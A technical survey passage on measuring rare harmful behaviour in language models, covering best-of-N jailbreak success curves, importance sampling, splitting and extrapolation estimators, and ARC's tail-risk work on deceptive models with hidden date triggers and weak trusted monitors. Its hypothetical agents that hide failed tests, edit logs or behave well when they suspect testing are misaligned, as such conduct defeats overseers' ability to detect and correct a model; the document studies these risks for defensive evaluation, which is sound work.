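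Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a similar method called SABER. The tester makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The main version then uses only α and the success rate already observed:

predicted success rate at N = 1 − (1 − success rate at n) · (n / N)^α

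In the worked case, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 multiplies the remaining 57% by 0.316, which leaves 18% and predicts a success rate of 82%. The true figure is 78%. The prediction is a little high because the power law becomes accurate only when n is well above β, and 100 is only twice 49.5. A larger α means that the remaining share shrinks faster. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

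Feng and colleagues tested SABER by sending the 159 HarmBench requests to GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using three automated attackers and two judges, for 12 combinations in all. They ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then gave the method only 100 of them. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. Using each request's observed frequency directly, as in the 43% calculation above, gave an average error of 12.04 points. SABER's worst prediction was 82.5%, when the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low and so understated the risk.

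SABER assumes that attempts on a request are independent and have a fixed chance of success, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution across requests. The second assumption passed a statistical test in 9 of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues point to unusually many requests that nearly always or almost never succeeded in the combinations where it did worse. The method also assumes that every request has some chance of success. If a share π of requests has no chance, for instance because a filter always blocks the answer, the curve levels off at 1 − π. Feng and colleagues give a formula for that case, but 100 attempts can't show whether a request's chance of success is zero or 1 in 100,000.

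Their simulations also qualify the earlier advice to try as many prompts as possible once each. That is the best way to estimate an average rate, but the extrapolation depends on how much the requests differ, and one attempt per request gives no information about that. With 10,000 attempts in total, they estimated α most precisely by making about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

Biroli disputes the power law itself. He ran five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, another standard set. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, with no sign of settling. He proposes instead that the logarithm of the per-request probability roughly follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely small probabilities than a Beta distribution, so success keeps accelerating.

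On two Qwen models, he made 100 random variations of each request and drew 300 responses to each variation. He fitted his own distribution to all the responses and a Beta distribution to results from the same variations, then predicted the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000 variations with one response each. His predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, while those from the Beta distribution were wrong by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 2 on the other. On the smaller model, though, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. His account would also explain why SABER tends to predict too little success. Extrapolating to ten times the number of attempts with a Beta distribution seems fairly safe, judging by SABER's results, but extrapolating to a hundred times depends heavily on the shape the tester assumes near zero, where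 there are almost no data.

The choice of judge matters at least as much as the distribution. In Biroli's experiment, one judge flagged 4.4% of the responses and a stricter one flagged 0.3% of the same responses. When people reviewed a sample without knowing the verdicts, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Under the first judge, the hardest request for the smaller Qwen model seemed to succeed about once in 100 attempts. Under the second, the fitted curve gave a rate of about once in 20,000. With enough attempts, false alarms alone can make every request seem to succeed. Biroli's curves kept their general shape under both judges, but he warns that their absolute levels aren't the rates of harm that people would find.

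### Which findings apply to reasoning traces

Best-of-N describes a user who wants the harmful response, tries again after every refusal and needs only one success. When a coding agent occasionally hides a failed test, the prompt doesn't ask for anything harmful, nobody rewords it 10,000 times, and the user normally takes the first result. The risk on one task is then p, rather than the chance of at least one event in 10,000 attempts. Also, the success rates measure harmful responses, but a monitor may be looking for a plan in a trace that ends in a harmless response.

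Another important difference is that best-of-N randomly varies the prompt. Biroli drew many responses to each altered prompt, so he could separate the effect of the alteration from that of ordinary resampling. Some altered prompts succeeded far more often than others. He trained a simple probe to predict these differences from the model's internal activations after it had read the prompt but before it had written anything. The probe accounted for 69% of the variation in success rate on data it hadn't seen. The success of a best-of-N attempt therefore depends in large part on which altered prompts it happens to try. A monitor that resamples one fixed prompt can find rare paths, but not the rare prompts that best-of-N also finds.

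The curve, however, requires neither an adversary nor changes to the prompt between attempts. When models attempted each mathematics problem 10,000 times, their average success still followed a power law, with exponents from 0.19 to 0.37. Whenever an event's probability differs between prompts, the average chance of seeing it at least once rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the mean probability suggests. Deceptive traces should follow the same pattern if some tasks provoke deception much more than others.

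How much the probability of deception varies between tasks in ordinary use is an open question. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the power laws arise partly because test designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty. They add that researchers are more likely to be interested in a neat power law than in a messy curve. Companies don't choose their everyday coding tasks for varied difficulty, so the probability of deception across those tasks could have almost any distribution. A tester can check for variation by sampling each task several times. If the number of deceptive responses varies between tasks more than chance would explain, the tasks have different probabilities of deception, and a fitted distribution will predict better than a single average.

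Another finding that carries over to reasoning monitors is that low probabilities are seldom exactly zero. The formula that turns scores into token probabilities never gives zero, so without a cut-off such as top-p, a model has some chance of writing any text, but that chance could be 1 in 10^40. The counts from repeated attempts are more informative. With the stricter labels, at most 43 of Biroli's 400 requests produced no harmful response in 10,000 attempts each on a Qwen model. Angell and colleagues, who didn't vary their prompts, found far more such requests on some models, including 82% of those they gave to Olmo-3-7B. In both studies, getting no harmful responses to a request only shows, by the rule of three, that p is probably below 0.03%. Similarly, a task with no deceptive traces in 100 samples has a low but unknown probability of producing one, and the tasks that did produce some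 give an idea of how low it might be.

The chance of a success also depends on whether the samples come from one prompt or many, and Feng and colleagues work out both cases. If all N attempts go to one randomly chosen request, the chance follows the slow curve in the middle column of the table. If each attempt goes to a new random request, the chance depends only on the mean probability and follows the fast curve in the right-hand column. A developer who reruns one task is in the first situation, while a model serving many users is closer to the second, though forecasts over new queries have their own problems.

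Kazdan and colleagues also assume that every attempt is a fresh draw with the same probability, and they exclude methods in which a model learns from its earlier attempts. Long agent runs break this assumption because an agent that fails a test, reads the error and tries again has added to its own prompt. Its chance of cheating may be quite different on the fifth try than on the first, so a tester should treat the whole run as one sample and restart from the beginning to get another.

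Neither the success rates nor the exponents transfer. Feng and colleagues describe the exponents as properties of a particular set of requests, attacker, model and judge. Across their 12 combinations, α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. Ten times as many attempts reduce the remaining share by less than a third at the lowest value and by about 96% at the highest. A tester who used an exponent from jailbreak research to predict deceptive reasoning could be badly wrong in either direction.

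The numbers also shouldn't be reused because the models are old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were current in 2024. Feng and colleagues left out GPT-5.2 because of cost, and Biroli says work on the leading models would have exceeded his computing budget and broken the providers' terms of service. A developer testing its own model has no such legal obstacle and can afford many more samples. It could fit the same kind of curve directly to deceptive traces, provided its judge's false positive rate is much lower than the model's rate of deception.

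## Estimating harmful-output probabilities too small to count

A curve fitted to a whole set of prompts can't give the probability of a harmful event on one particular task. If 10,000 samples on that task produced no such event, estimating the probability by drawing more samples soon takes too much compute. Physicists and engineers faced the same problem with rare molecular events and structural failures, and researchers are now adapting their methods to language models.

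The methods below keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random sampling produces harmful output. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead treat the prompt as random and the model's response to it as fixed.

### Importance sampling

The altered model from which importance sampling draws is the proposal model, and the correction for using it works as follows. Write P(x) for the probability that the original model gives to a complete output x, Q(x) for the proposal's probability, and h(x) for the judge's verdict, which is 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The per-prompt probability is the total probability of all harmful outputs:

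p = Σ P(x) · h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · h(x)

The second sum is an average over outputs from the proposal model. A tester can therefore draw k samples from that model and compute

estimate of p = (1/k) · Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

The ratio w is the sample's weight, which is below 1 for outputs that the proposal model produces more often than the original model does and above 1 for those it produces less often. Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to p for any proposal model that can produce every harmful output the original model can.

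Suppose the original model produces a harmful output with probability 0.0001 and the proposal model produces one 20% of the time. In 500 samples from the original model, the expected number of harmful outputs is 0.05, and there is about a 95% chance of seeing none. In 500 samples from the proposal model, about 100 are harmful. Harmful outputs as a group are 2,000 times as common under the proposal model as under the original, so their average weight is 1/2,000, or 0.0005. The estimated probability is therefore 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001.

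To compute the weights, the tester needs the probability of every token under both models, at the temperature and top-p that users will get. A sample gets a weight of zero if it contains a token that top-p would have removed, because the original model could never have written that sample.

The estimate can still be poor, even with 100 harmful samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split its error into two parts. If s is the share of the proposal's samples that are harmful, and V is the variance of the weights among those harmful samples divided by the square of their mean, then

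relative error = √((1 − s + V) / (s · k))

Making the event common helps by raising s, but V can offset this gain. V measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different harmful outputs. If the proposal makes every harmful output exactly 2,000 times likelier, all the weights are equal and V is zero. The table shows how the worked example changes as V grows.

| Unevenness of the weights (V) | Relative error from 500 proposal samples | Naive samples for the same error | Saving |
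|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | about 1.25 million | 2,500 times |
| 10 | 33% | about 93,000 | 185 times |
| 100 | 100% | about 9,900 | 20 times |

Uneven weights are dangerous because the samples may not reveal them. Suppose a coding agent can cause the harmful event by deleting a failing test or by editing the log, and the original model does each with a probability of 0.00005. The proposal model deletes the test in 19.99% of its samples and edits the log in 0.01%. A tester who draws 500 samples will usually see about 100 deleted tests, all with similar small weights, and no edited logs. The estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true value, and nothing in the data looks wrong. About one tester in 20 will see an edited log. Its weight is 0.5, so that one sample raises the estimate to about 0.001, ten times the true value. The average over all testers is correct, but hardly any individual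 tester gets the right answer. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage.

Importance sampling also leaves the judge's mistakes uncorrected, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's outputs, including false positives. In the worked example, a harmless sample has an average weight of 1.25, which is 2,500 times that of a harmful one, so a single false positive among the 500 samples adds 0.0025 on average to an estimate that should be 0.0001. Reviewers should therefore start with the flagged samples that have the largest weights, since these are either false positives or harmful outputs reached by a route the proposal model rarely samples.

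### Steered proposals

Angell and colleagues obtain their proposal by activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activations while it runs. Stronger steering makes harmful outputs more common but also moves them further from what the original model would write, so s and V rise together.

Two other settings make the proposal more like the original model. One blends the two models' probabilities at every token. The other uses the steered model for the first part of the output and the original for the rest, so the weight stops changing after the switch. An automated search tries combinations of the three settings on a tenth of the requests and picks the combination that should give the least variable estimates. The tester then uses that proposal for every request.

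Importance sampling with 1,000 samples per request gave estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 naive samples on the StrongREJECT requests and five open models described earlier. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough for probabilities around 0.0001. They also tested two of the models on 20 leading questions designed to draw out sycophancy and 20 designed to draw out hallucination. Importance sampling did at least as well as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

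A saving of 20 is far below the 2,500 that perfectly even weights would allow in the worked example. It is about what V = 100 would give, which suggests that coverage limits these proposals more than the frequency of harmful samples does.

The comparison with naive counts also covers only probabilities down to about 0.0001, because Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Some of their published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion for a request to Phi-4. Nobody could confirm a figure that small by counting, and under-coverage could easily make it too low by a large factor.

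Steering requires the model's weights and examples of the behaviour, both to find the direction of the shift and to tune the settings. Examples of refusals are easy to collect, but Yang and colleagues point out that finding examples of a kind of deception nobody has yet seen the model commit is itself a rare-event problem.

### Trained proposals

Yang and colleagues avoid needing examples by training a copy of the model as the proposal. The training rewards a stand-in signal that tends to accompany the event, and penalises the copy for moving away from the original at each token. The method adjusts the strength of the penalty during training according to how uneven the weights have become.

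Yang and colleagues deliberately kept most of their events simple. In the main test, the event is that one chosen token, such as the name "Harbaugh", appears somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. This event isn't harmful, but its probability can be measured very accurately even if it never occurs in a sampled run. At every step of an ordinary run, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including the chosen one. Adding up the chosen token's probabilities along each run, until the token first appears, and averaging these sums over many runs gives the chance that it appears at all. With about a million runs, this method estimated a probability of 4 in a billion to within 1%. Yang and colleagues could then check their proposals on events far too rare to measure by counting.

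For tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while naive sampling needed 92 million. Including training, the method took about 37 minutes of computing instead of 25 days, a speedup of roughly 950 times. The speedup stayed above 800 times at all three output lengths and every level of accuracy in the comparison.

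A factor of ten is a loose target, but it is useful when the alternative is not knowing whether a failure happens once in a thousand runs or once in a billion. Training one proposal took as much computing time as about 46,000 ordinary samples, so the method saves time only for events that would otherwise need more samples than that. The savings also shrank quickly as events became more complicated. For events that required three particular words, the largest saving was a factor of 35 if the words had to appear in order and 11 if they could appear in any order. When the three ordered words were common enough to appear in 1 of every 400 outputs, the method was about 60 times slower than counting.

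A stand-in signal is harder to choose for a harmful plan than for three words, because the plan is much more complicated. Yang and colleagues suggest using a condition that must hold for the event to occur. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, the signal could be the delete command alone. A signal that is too broad wastes samples on harmless outputs, but one that is too narrow is worse, because training will miss some routes to the event and this won't be visible in the penalty or the weights.

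Both models were also small, with about 120 million parameters in GPT-2 Small and 2.6 billion in Gemma-2. Errors were generally bigger on Gemma-2, possibly because its vocabulary is five times as large as GPT-2's.

### Splitting promising outputs

Splitting methods sample only from the original model. They pause generation partway through, assess the unfinished outputs, and generate more continuations from those that seem likely to become harmful. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a version borrowed from simulations of protein molecules.

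Suppose a tester starts 100 outputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them after a few dozen tokens, when 98 look ordinary and 2 look suspicious. The tester evens up the groups by keeping 50 of the ordinary outputs and making 50 copies from the 2 suspicious ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so each ordinary output now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 and each suspicious one 0.02/50 = 0.0004. The copies soon diverge because the model draws new tokens for each. After several rounds, the estimate of p is the total weight of the outputs that the judge counts as harmful. With only one round, if 5 of the 50 suspicious outputs were harmful, the estimate would be 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. If p is 0.002, 100 naive samples would contain 0.2 harmful outputs on average, so the tester would probably have seen none.

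Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the tester sorts the outputs. Bad sorting can still make it much noisier. Sorting by the judge's score, the obvious choice, works badly early on, before a harmful output has become visibly harmful. Liu and colleagues got better results by grouping outputs with similar internal activations at first and switching to the judge's score later.

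The measured savings are modest. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance that TinyStories-33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, would produce a toxic story from one prompt. The best version of their method was about twice as efficient as naive sampling. Sorting by the score alone was less than half as efficient as naive sampling, and sorting at random was even worse. They report that the best versions came within 1% to 4% of the reference value of 1.24 in 100,000. But that value is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so it is uncertain by nearly 30%. Estimates from individual runs also varied by more than the probability they were estimating.

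They also compared Weighted Ensemble with steered proposals on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, where Weighted Ensemble came closer to the reference values. This comparison doesn't establish much. On a disinformation request, the steered model gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than the original's 2.6%, so steering didn't make them more common, as a proposal should. The events were also common enough to estimate by counting. With 1,024 naive samples, the standard error on that request would have been 0.5 percentage points, the same as the spread of the Weighted Ensemble estimates. On a third request, with a rate of 0.25%, Weighted Ensemble did look better than counting, though over only five repetitions.

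Samples from splitting remain usable if the definition of the event changes. Liu and colleagues ran each method with a strict toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, the steered proposal and a second proposal-based method each underestimated the rate by about 60%, because their samples had concentrated on the original event. The splitting estimates were off by 1% to 14%. A tester who expects disagreement about what counts as deception may value this more than greater efficiency.

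The method fails when an unfinished output contains no sign of the harm to come. If an agent decides to hide a failed test because of one unlikely token near the end, the earlier sorting doesn't help. Repeated copying can also leave most of the final outputs descended from the same few beginnings. Yang and colleagues saw this when they tried twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a related method that chooses which unfinished outputs to copy by looking ahead from each one. On ten events with probabilities from one in a million to one in a billion, their version was slightly less efficient than naive sampling.

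### Markov chain sampling

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, take one complete output, cut it at a random point, let the model write a new ending and score the result on the property of interest. The new output replaces the old one if it scores higher, and if it scores lower it may still do so, with a probability that depends on the size of the drop. Thousands of these steps form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each output depends only on the one before.

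The chain oversamples high-scoring outputs by a known amount, so a reweighting formula can recover the original probabilities. In practice the researchers start with a weak preference for high scores, strengthen it in stages and combine the outputs from all the stages. The model writes each new ending, so its token probabilities cancel out of the calculation. The method therefore doesn't need weights, activations or token probabilities. It is the only alternative to counting in this group that an outsider could run with completions alone, provided the interface lets the model continue from a partial output.

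Dorman and colleagues demonstrated the method on an even smaller story-writing model, with outputs of 100 tokens. They searched for stories that a standard readability formula scored as extremely hard to read, rather than for harmful outputs. Using the same number of tokens, the chain reached outputs orders of magnitude rarer than any among 4 million ordinary samples. Many were degenerate text, such as a character's name that repeats the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, to which the model assigned fairly high probability once the repetition had begun. If a harmful event is defined by a score, the outputs with the most extreme scores are likely to include similar text.

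Each step changes only the end of one output, so the chain can run for a long time without finding an isolated group of harmful outputs. Yang and colleagues tested the method on their token events, using 128,000 outputs per estimate. The estimate was accurate for an event with a probability of 6 in 10,000 and about a third too low for one with a probability of 1 in 90,000. For three rarer events, the chain never found the token, so the estimate was zero. They didn't tune the chain for each event, so a specialist might do better. But a chain can pass the standard convergence checks and still have missed the event entirely. The method also needs a graded score to guide the search, which a judge that answers only yes or no doesn't provide.

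### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Developers often have a version of a model with less safety training, on which the rare behaviour is common. Pernice and Aranguri use such a version without computing any weights. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, appeared in May 2026 in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. It blends the two models' token scores as each token is drawn:

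blended score = α · (original score) + (1 − α) · (less safe score)

This is the less safe model at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. The harmful behaviour becomes steadily rarer as α increases. The tester measures its rate at several values of α where the behaviour is still easy to count, plots the logarithm of the rate against α, and extends a straight line through the points to α = 1.

Suppose the model complies with a harmful request 16% of the time at α = 0.55, 5% at 0.60 and 1.6% at 0.65. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.1 increase in α, so extrapolating this trend gives a rate of about 5 in a million at α = 1. If the log of the rate actually falls 10% faster, the real rate at α = 1 is 2.5 times lower than this estimate. The slope is hard to estimate precisely because 100 samples at α = 0.65 would contain only one or two compliant answers.

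Pernice and Aranguri tested this method on Qwen 3 4B, using HarmBench requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. They had 100,000 samples for each request and measured how well the method separated requests that drew at least one compliant answer from those that drew none. The method matched naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples.

That measure is the chance that the method gives a higher estimate to a request from the first group than to one from the second. It depends only on ranking, so a method that overstated every rate a hundredfold would score just as well. Ranking is good enough for deciding which prompts deserve more testing, but it doesn't establish that the estimated probabilities are accurate. Readers can compare the line with the measured rate in the post's plots for individual requests, but the headline saving doesn't refer to the number of samples needed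 for an accurate rate.

It also reports that extrapolation beat importance sampling by a wide margin. But the importance sampling it tested drew whole answers from the less safe model, without the blending, handover or automated search that Angell and colleagues use to keep weights even. A tuned proposal would probably have done better, but nobody has yet compared one with extrapolation.

The straight line was observed in one pair of models. Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere, and there is no general reason it should. If the less safe model misbehaves differently from the original, the line could reflect a behaviour that disappears before α reaches 1, while another behaviour replaces it undetected.

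### Why long reasoning traces are hard

Most of these experiments used short outputs, but a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens. This difference in length matters greatly for importance sampling, because each weight is a product with one factor for every token the model writes.

The usual measure of how far two models differ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, which is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token is small, roughly the difference between choosing two words with equal probability and choosing them 57% and 43% of the time. But divergences add up along the output, reaching 2 nats after 200 tokens and 100 nats after 10,000.

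The number of samples needed grows roughly as the exponential of that total. Yang and colleagues use a related quantity, the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the unequally weighted ones. It equals the real sample size multiplied by e^(−D), where D is a version of the divergence that penalises large weights more heavily. This factor is about 1 in 7 when D is 2 nats and 1 in 10^43 when D is 100 nats.

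The same relation gives a break-even length. Among harmful outputs, 1 + V equals e^D, so from the error formula importance sampling beats counting only if

D < ln(s / p)

In the worked example, s / p is 2,000 and its logarithm is 7.6, so at 0.01 nats per token the proposal loses its advantage after about 760 tokens. For an event with probability one in a billion, the limit is about 1,900 tokens. To gain any advantage on a 10,000-token trace for an event with probability 1 in 10,000, a tester would need a proposal that stayed within 0.00076 nats per token of the original on harmful traces and still produced the event a fifth of the time.

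These figures are rough because divergence isn't spread evenly over a trace. The experiments of Yang and colleagues don't contradict them, but don't test them either, since they only went from 10 to 50 tokens, and 50 tokens is about one paragraph. Over that range, the number of samples needed rose only from about 350 to 1,100, and it was lower at 30 tokens than at 10. Their training penalises divergence at every token, which presumably helped.

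Only text that the model writes counts towards the total. A long prompt adds nothing, and neither do the files and tool outputs that an agent reads, provided that the environment behaves the same under both models.

Handing over to the original model after the first few hundred tokens also caps the total, which works if the harmful plan starts early and the original model tends to carry it through. Blending at every token gives weaker protection than it seems to, because even if a tenth of each token's probability comes from the original model and no single factor can exceed 10, 200 factors can still multiply to 10^200. It is safer to draw a tenth of the samples entirely from the original model and compute every weight against the mixture. No weight can then exceed 10 at any length, and the estimate is never much worse than naive sampling with a tenth of the budget.

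Angell and colleagues propose an extension to reasoning models but didn't test it, for lack of computing power. It treats the trace r and the answer a as one output and weights them together:

w = P(r, a) / Q(r, a)

Even if the judge reads only the answer, the weight has to cover the whole trace, because computing the probability of the answer alone would require an infeasible sum over every trace that could have led to it. The weight for a one-line harmful answer after a 10,000-token trace therefore includes a factor for each of those 10,000 tokens. The formula is still correct, but the break-even calculation suggests that for traces this long, the proposal would have to be extremely close to the target distribution.

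In some cases, the tester can save compute by letting the original model write the trace and using the proposal only for the answer, so that the trace contributes a factor of exactly 1. This should work if the model sometimes gives a harmful answer after ordinary reasoning. It won't help if the harm depends on a rare plan in the trace, because the proposal doesn't make that plan more common.

As of early December 2026, there was no known test of any of these estimators on long reasoning traces. Qwen 3 4B can write a trace before it answers, but Pernice and Aranguri don't say whether they turned that mode on. Splitting and extrapolation look more promising for long traces than importance sampling, because neither multiplies ratios over tokens. But splitting needs a signal that predicts harm thousands of tokens ahead. With extrapolation, small changes to the blended scores may have large effects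 by the end of a long trace, which could bend the straight line the method relies on.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Tested on | Rarest events with a measured reference | Saving over naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Weights, examples of the behaviour | Five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times |
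| Trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | Weights, a stand-in signal | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, 10 to 50 tokens | About 1 in a billion | Over 800 times for rare single tokens, at most 35 for combinations |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Activations, for the better version | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | About 1 in 80,000 | About 2 times |
| Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | Completions from a chosen point, a graded score | TinyStories-8M, and GPT-2 Small in a rival's test | About 1 in 90,000 | No single figure |
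| Logit Path Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token scores from the model and a less safe variant | Qwen 3 4B | About 1 in 100,000 | Up to 30 times, for ranking prompts |

If the event occurs in at least 1 of every 1,000 samples, naive sampling is usually the best choice. A run of 10,000 samples will contain ten or more events on average, and there is no need to tune a proposal distribution or rely on its accuracy. For ordered three-word events, the trained proposals saved more compute than their training used only once the event's probability fell to somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 30,000.

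For rarer events, the choice of method depends on access to the model. Outsiders testing a closed model can usually only count harmful outputs. If the interface lets them restart the model from a partial output and they have a graded score, a Markov chain may let them estimate somewhat smaller probabilities. The other methods in the table are mainly for developers and people working on open models.

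Someone with full access should first check whether the event can be identified by a single token, such as the name of a forbidden tool at the point where an agent chooses its next action. If it can, averaging the model's probability for that token over ordinary runs is simpler than any method in the table and works for traces of any length. The average can miss a rare plan that would make the token likely, so it is most reliable when the probability doesn't vary widely from run to run.

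For other events in outputs of up to a few hundred tokens, a steered proposal is the natural starting point for probabilities down to perhaps one in a million. For rarer events, a proposal is worth training if there is a good stand-in signal. Splitting suits a tester who hasn't settled the definition of the event.

With traces of several thousand tokens, the most defensible plan is to rank the prompts by extrapolation, then sample the worst ones many times and count the harmful outputs. This won't measure one-in-a-million events, but its estimates don't depend on an untested assumption.

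Before relying on any of these methods for events too rare to count, the tester should try it on the same model, with traces of the same length, using a prompt where the event occurs about once in 1,000 samples, and compare the estimate with a plain count. A method that matches the count there may still be wrong for rarer events. Running two methods that fail in different ways, such as a steered proposal and splitting, is a better check than running either one twice. If they disagree after people have ruled out false alarms, the higher estimate is usually the safer one to plan around, because missing a route to harm normally makes an estimate too low.

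## Estimating failures that only rare inputs trigger

Resampling can't expose a model like the earlier agent that falsifies test results only after a certain date. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a version that is harder to catch, in which the model works out the current year, perhaps from the dates in newspaper articles it reads, and misbehaves only from 2032 onwards. A tester could change the dates on the articles, but a capable model may notice that the rest of the news doesn't fit, conclude that it is being tested and keep behaving well. To trigger the failure, the tester would have to invent convincing news for 2032 or later.

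Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to estimate the chance of such a failure without finding an input that causes it. A developer could then reject or retrain a dangerous model before its trigger appeared.

### ARC's argument

The argument in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (September 2024) concerns an imaginary AI engineering assistant, M, which reads a project description x and suggests an action. ARC assumes that a catastrophe detector, C, can read the action and output 1 if it would cause large-scale harm and 0 if it wouldn't. If D is a probability distribution over project descriptions, the quantity to estimate is

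P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

The randomness now comes from the prompt. Hilton notes that the model's own random sampling can be treated as extra random bits in x, so the definition also covers rare reasoning paths.

Developers usually deal with rare failures by adversarial training. A red team (people or programs assigned to attack the model) searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer cause one. ARC gives three ways this could fail. Users may try inputs that the red team never considered, attackers may search harder than the red team did, and a model that suspects it is in training may deliberately behave well.

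ARC expects that a deceptive model of this last kind will still make mistakes. If it mistakes one test input in a billion for a real one, a red team that tries a million inputs has only a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, but the failure still has a nonzero probability that can be estimated. A harmless model's probability should be far lower, because catastrophic actions are complex and a model is unlikely to take one by accident. The estimate therefore only has to be accurate enough to distinguish a model that would sometimes cause a catastrophe deliberately from one that wouldn't.

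To show how an estimate could work without an example of the failure, ARC supposes that the detector fires only when an action is extreme in 20 respects at once. A researcher inspects the model's internals and finds a feature behind each of the 20, with each feature active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, all 20 are active at once with probability (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. That is too rare to observe by sampling, but a few thousand samples are enough to measure how often each feature is active.

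The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one cause switches on all 20 features, the true probability is 1 in 100, and a real trigger could easily be such a cause. Hilton describes a model with three neurons that check separate details of the news, such as the president's name. On made-up articles with random details, the three checks might pass independently and almost never together, but in 2032 they would all pass on every input. The estimate would then be far below the failure rate after release.

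The estimator could still be useful in training. Hilton suggests writing articles with the uncertain details filled in at random, so that some combination would trigger the failure even though the tester doesn't know which. The estimate would reflect that the three neurons together lead to catastrophe, and the developer would train the model to lower it. This would remove the dangerous branch without anyone having to predict how often the trigger will occur.

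The trigger does need some probability under D. A deceptive model could wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve one day, and no red team could include that solution in a prompt beforehand. ARC suggests adding noise to ordinary inputs or using other AI systems to produce realistic inputs, but accepts that these methods won't catch every deceptive model.

### The catastrophe detector

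ARC doesn't know how to build a sound detector. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each action a stronger system suggests. The weaker system would get more time and could question the stronger one and run experiments. It would flag anything it didn't understand.

This could go wrong in two ways. The stronger system may be capable of catastrophic actions that the weaker one cannot recognise, so the estimate could be close to zero for a very dangerous model. The detector may also raise false alarms, and if these are more common than a deceptive model's slips, a harmless model and a deceptive one will look the same.

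ARC replies that a detector with even a small chance of recognising each catastrophic action would be enough, because the deceptive model's estimate would still be higher than a harmless model's. This reply addresses missed catastrophes better than false alarms. ARC also thinks that finding a good estimation method is the harder problem, so it has put little work into detectors.

If a trusted system can recognise catastrophic actions, though, a developer could have it check every action before it takes effect, which might make estimation largely unnecessary. ARC assumes in its example that checking every output would cost too much. It also argues that some high-stakes situations may offer no safe fallback action, so blocking the model would itself be catastrophic. The second point is stronger, but it applies to few current uses. A coding agent can usually stop and wait for a person, but a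 system steering a power grid through an emergency may not be able to.

### Wu and Hilton's experiments

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on a much simpler problem. It used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, at temperature 0, so each input has exactly one next token. The "catastrophe" was the model outputting a particular rare token from a vocabulary of 48,262.

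Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions exactly. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another English words and a third pieces of Python code that start with "if". Each draws every token independently, so the inputs are mostly nonsense. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities of output tokens, then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for naive sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

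Two of the four methods use importance sampling, but they alter the distribution of inputs instead of the model. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* still draws each input token independently, but favours those that raise the target token's score. If pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, the new one is

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x) / T)

where sᵢ(x) is the average effect on the target's score of putting x there, estimated from the model's gradients, and T controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. The method updates these effects after every batch of samples.

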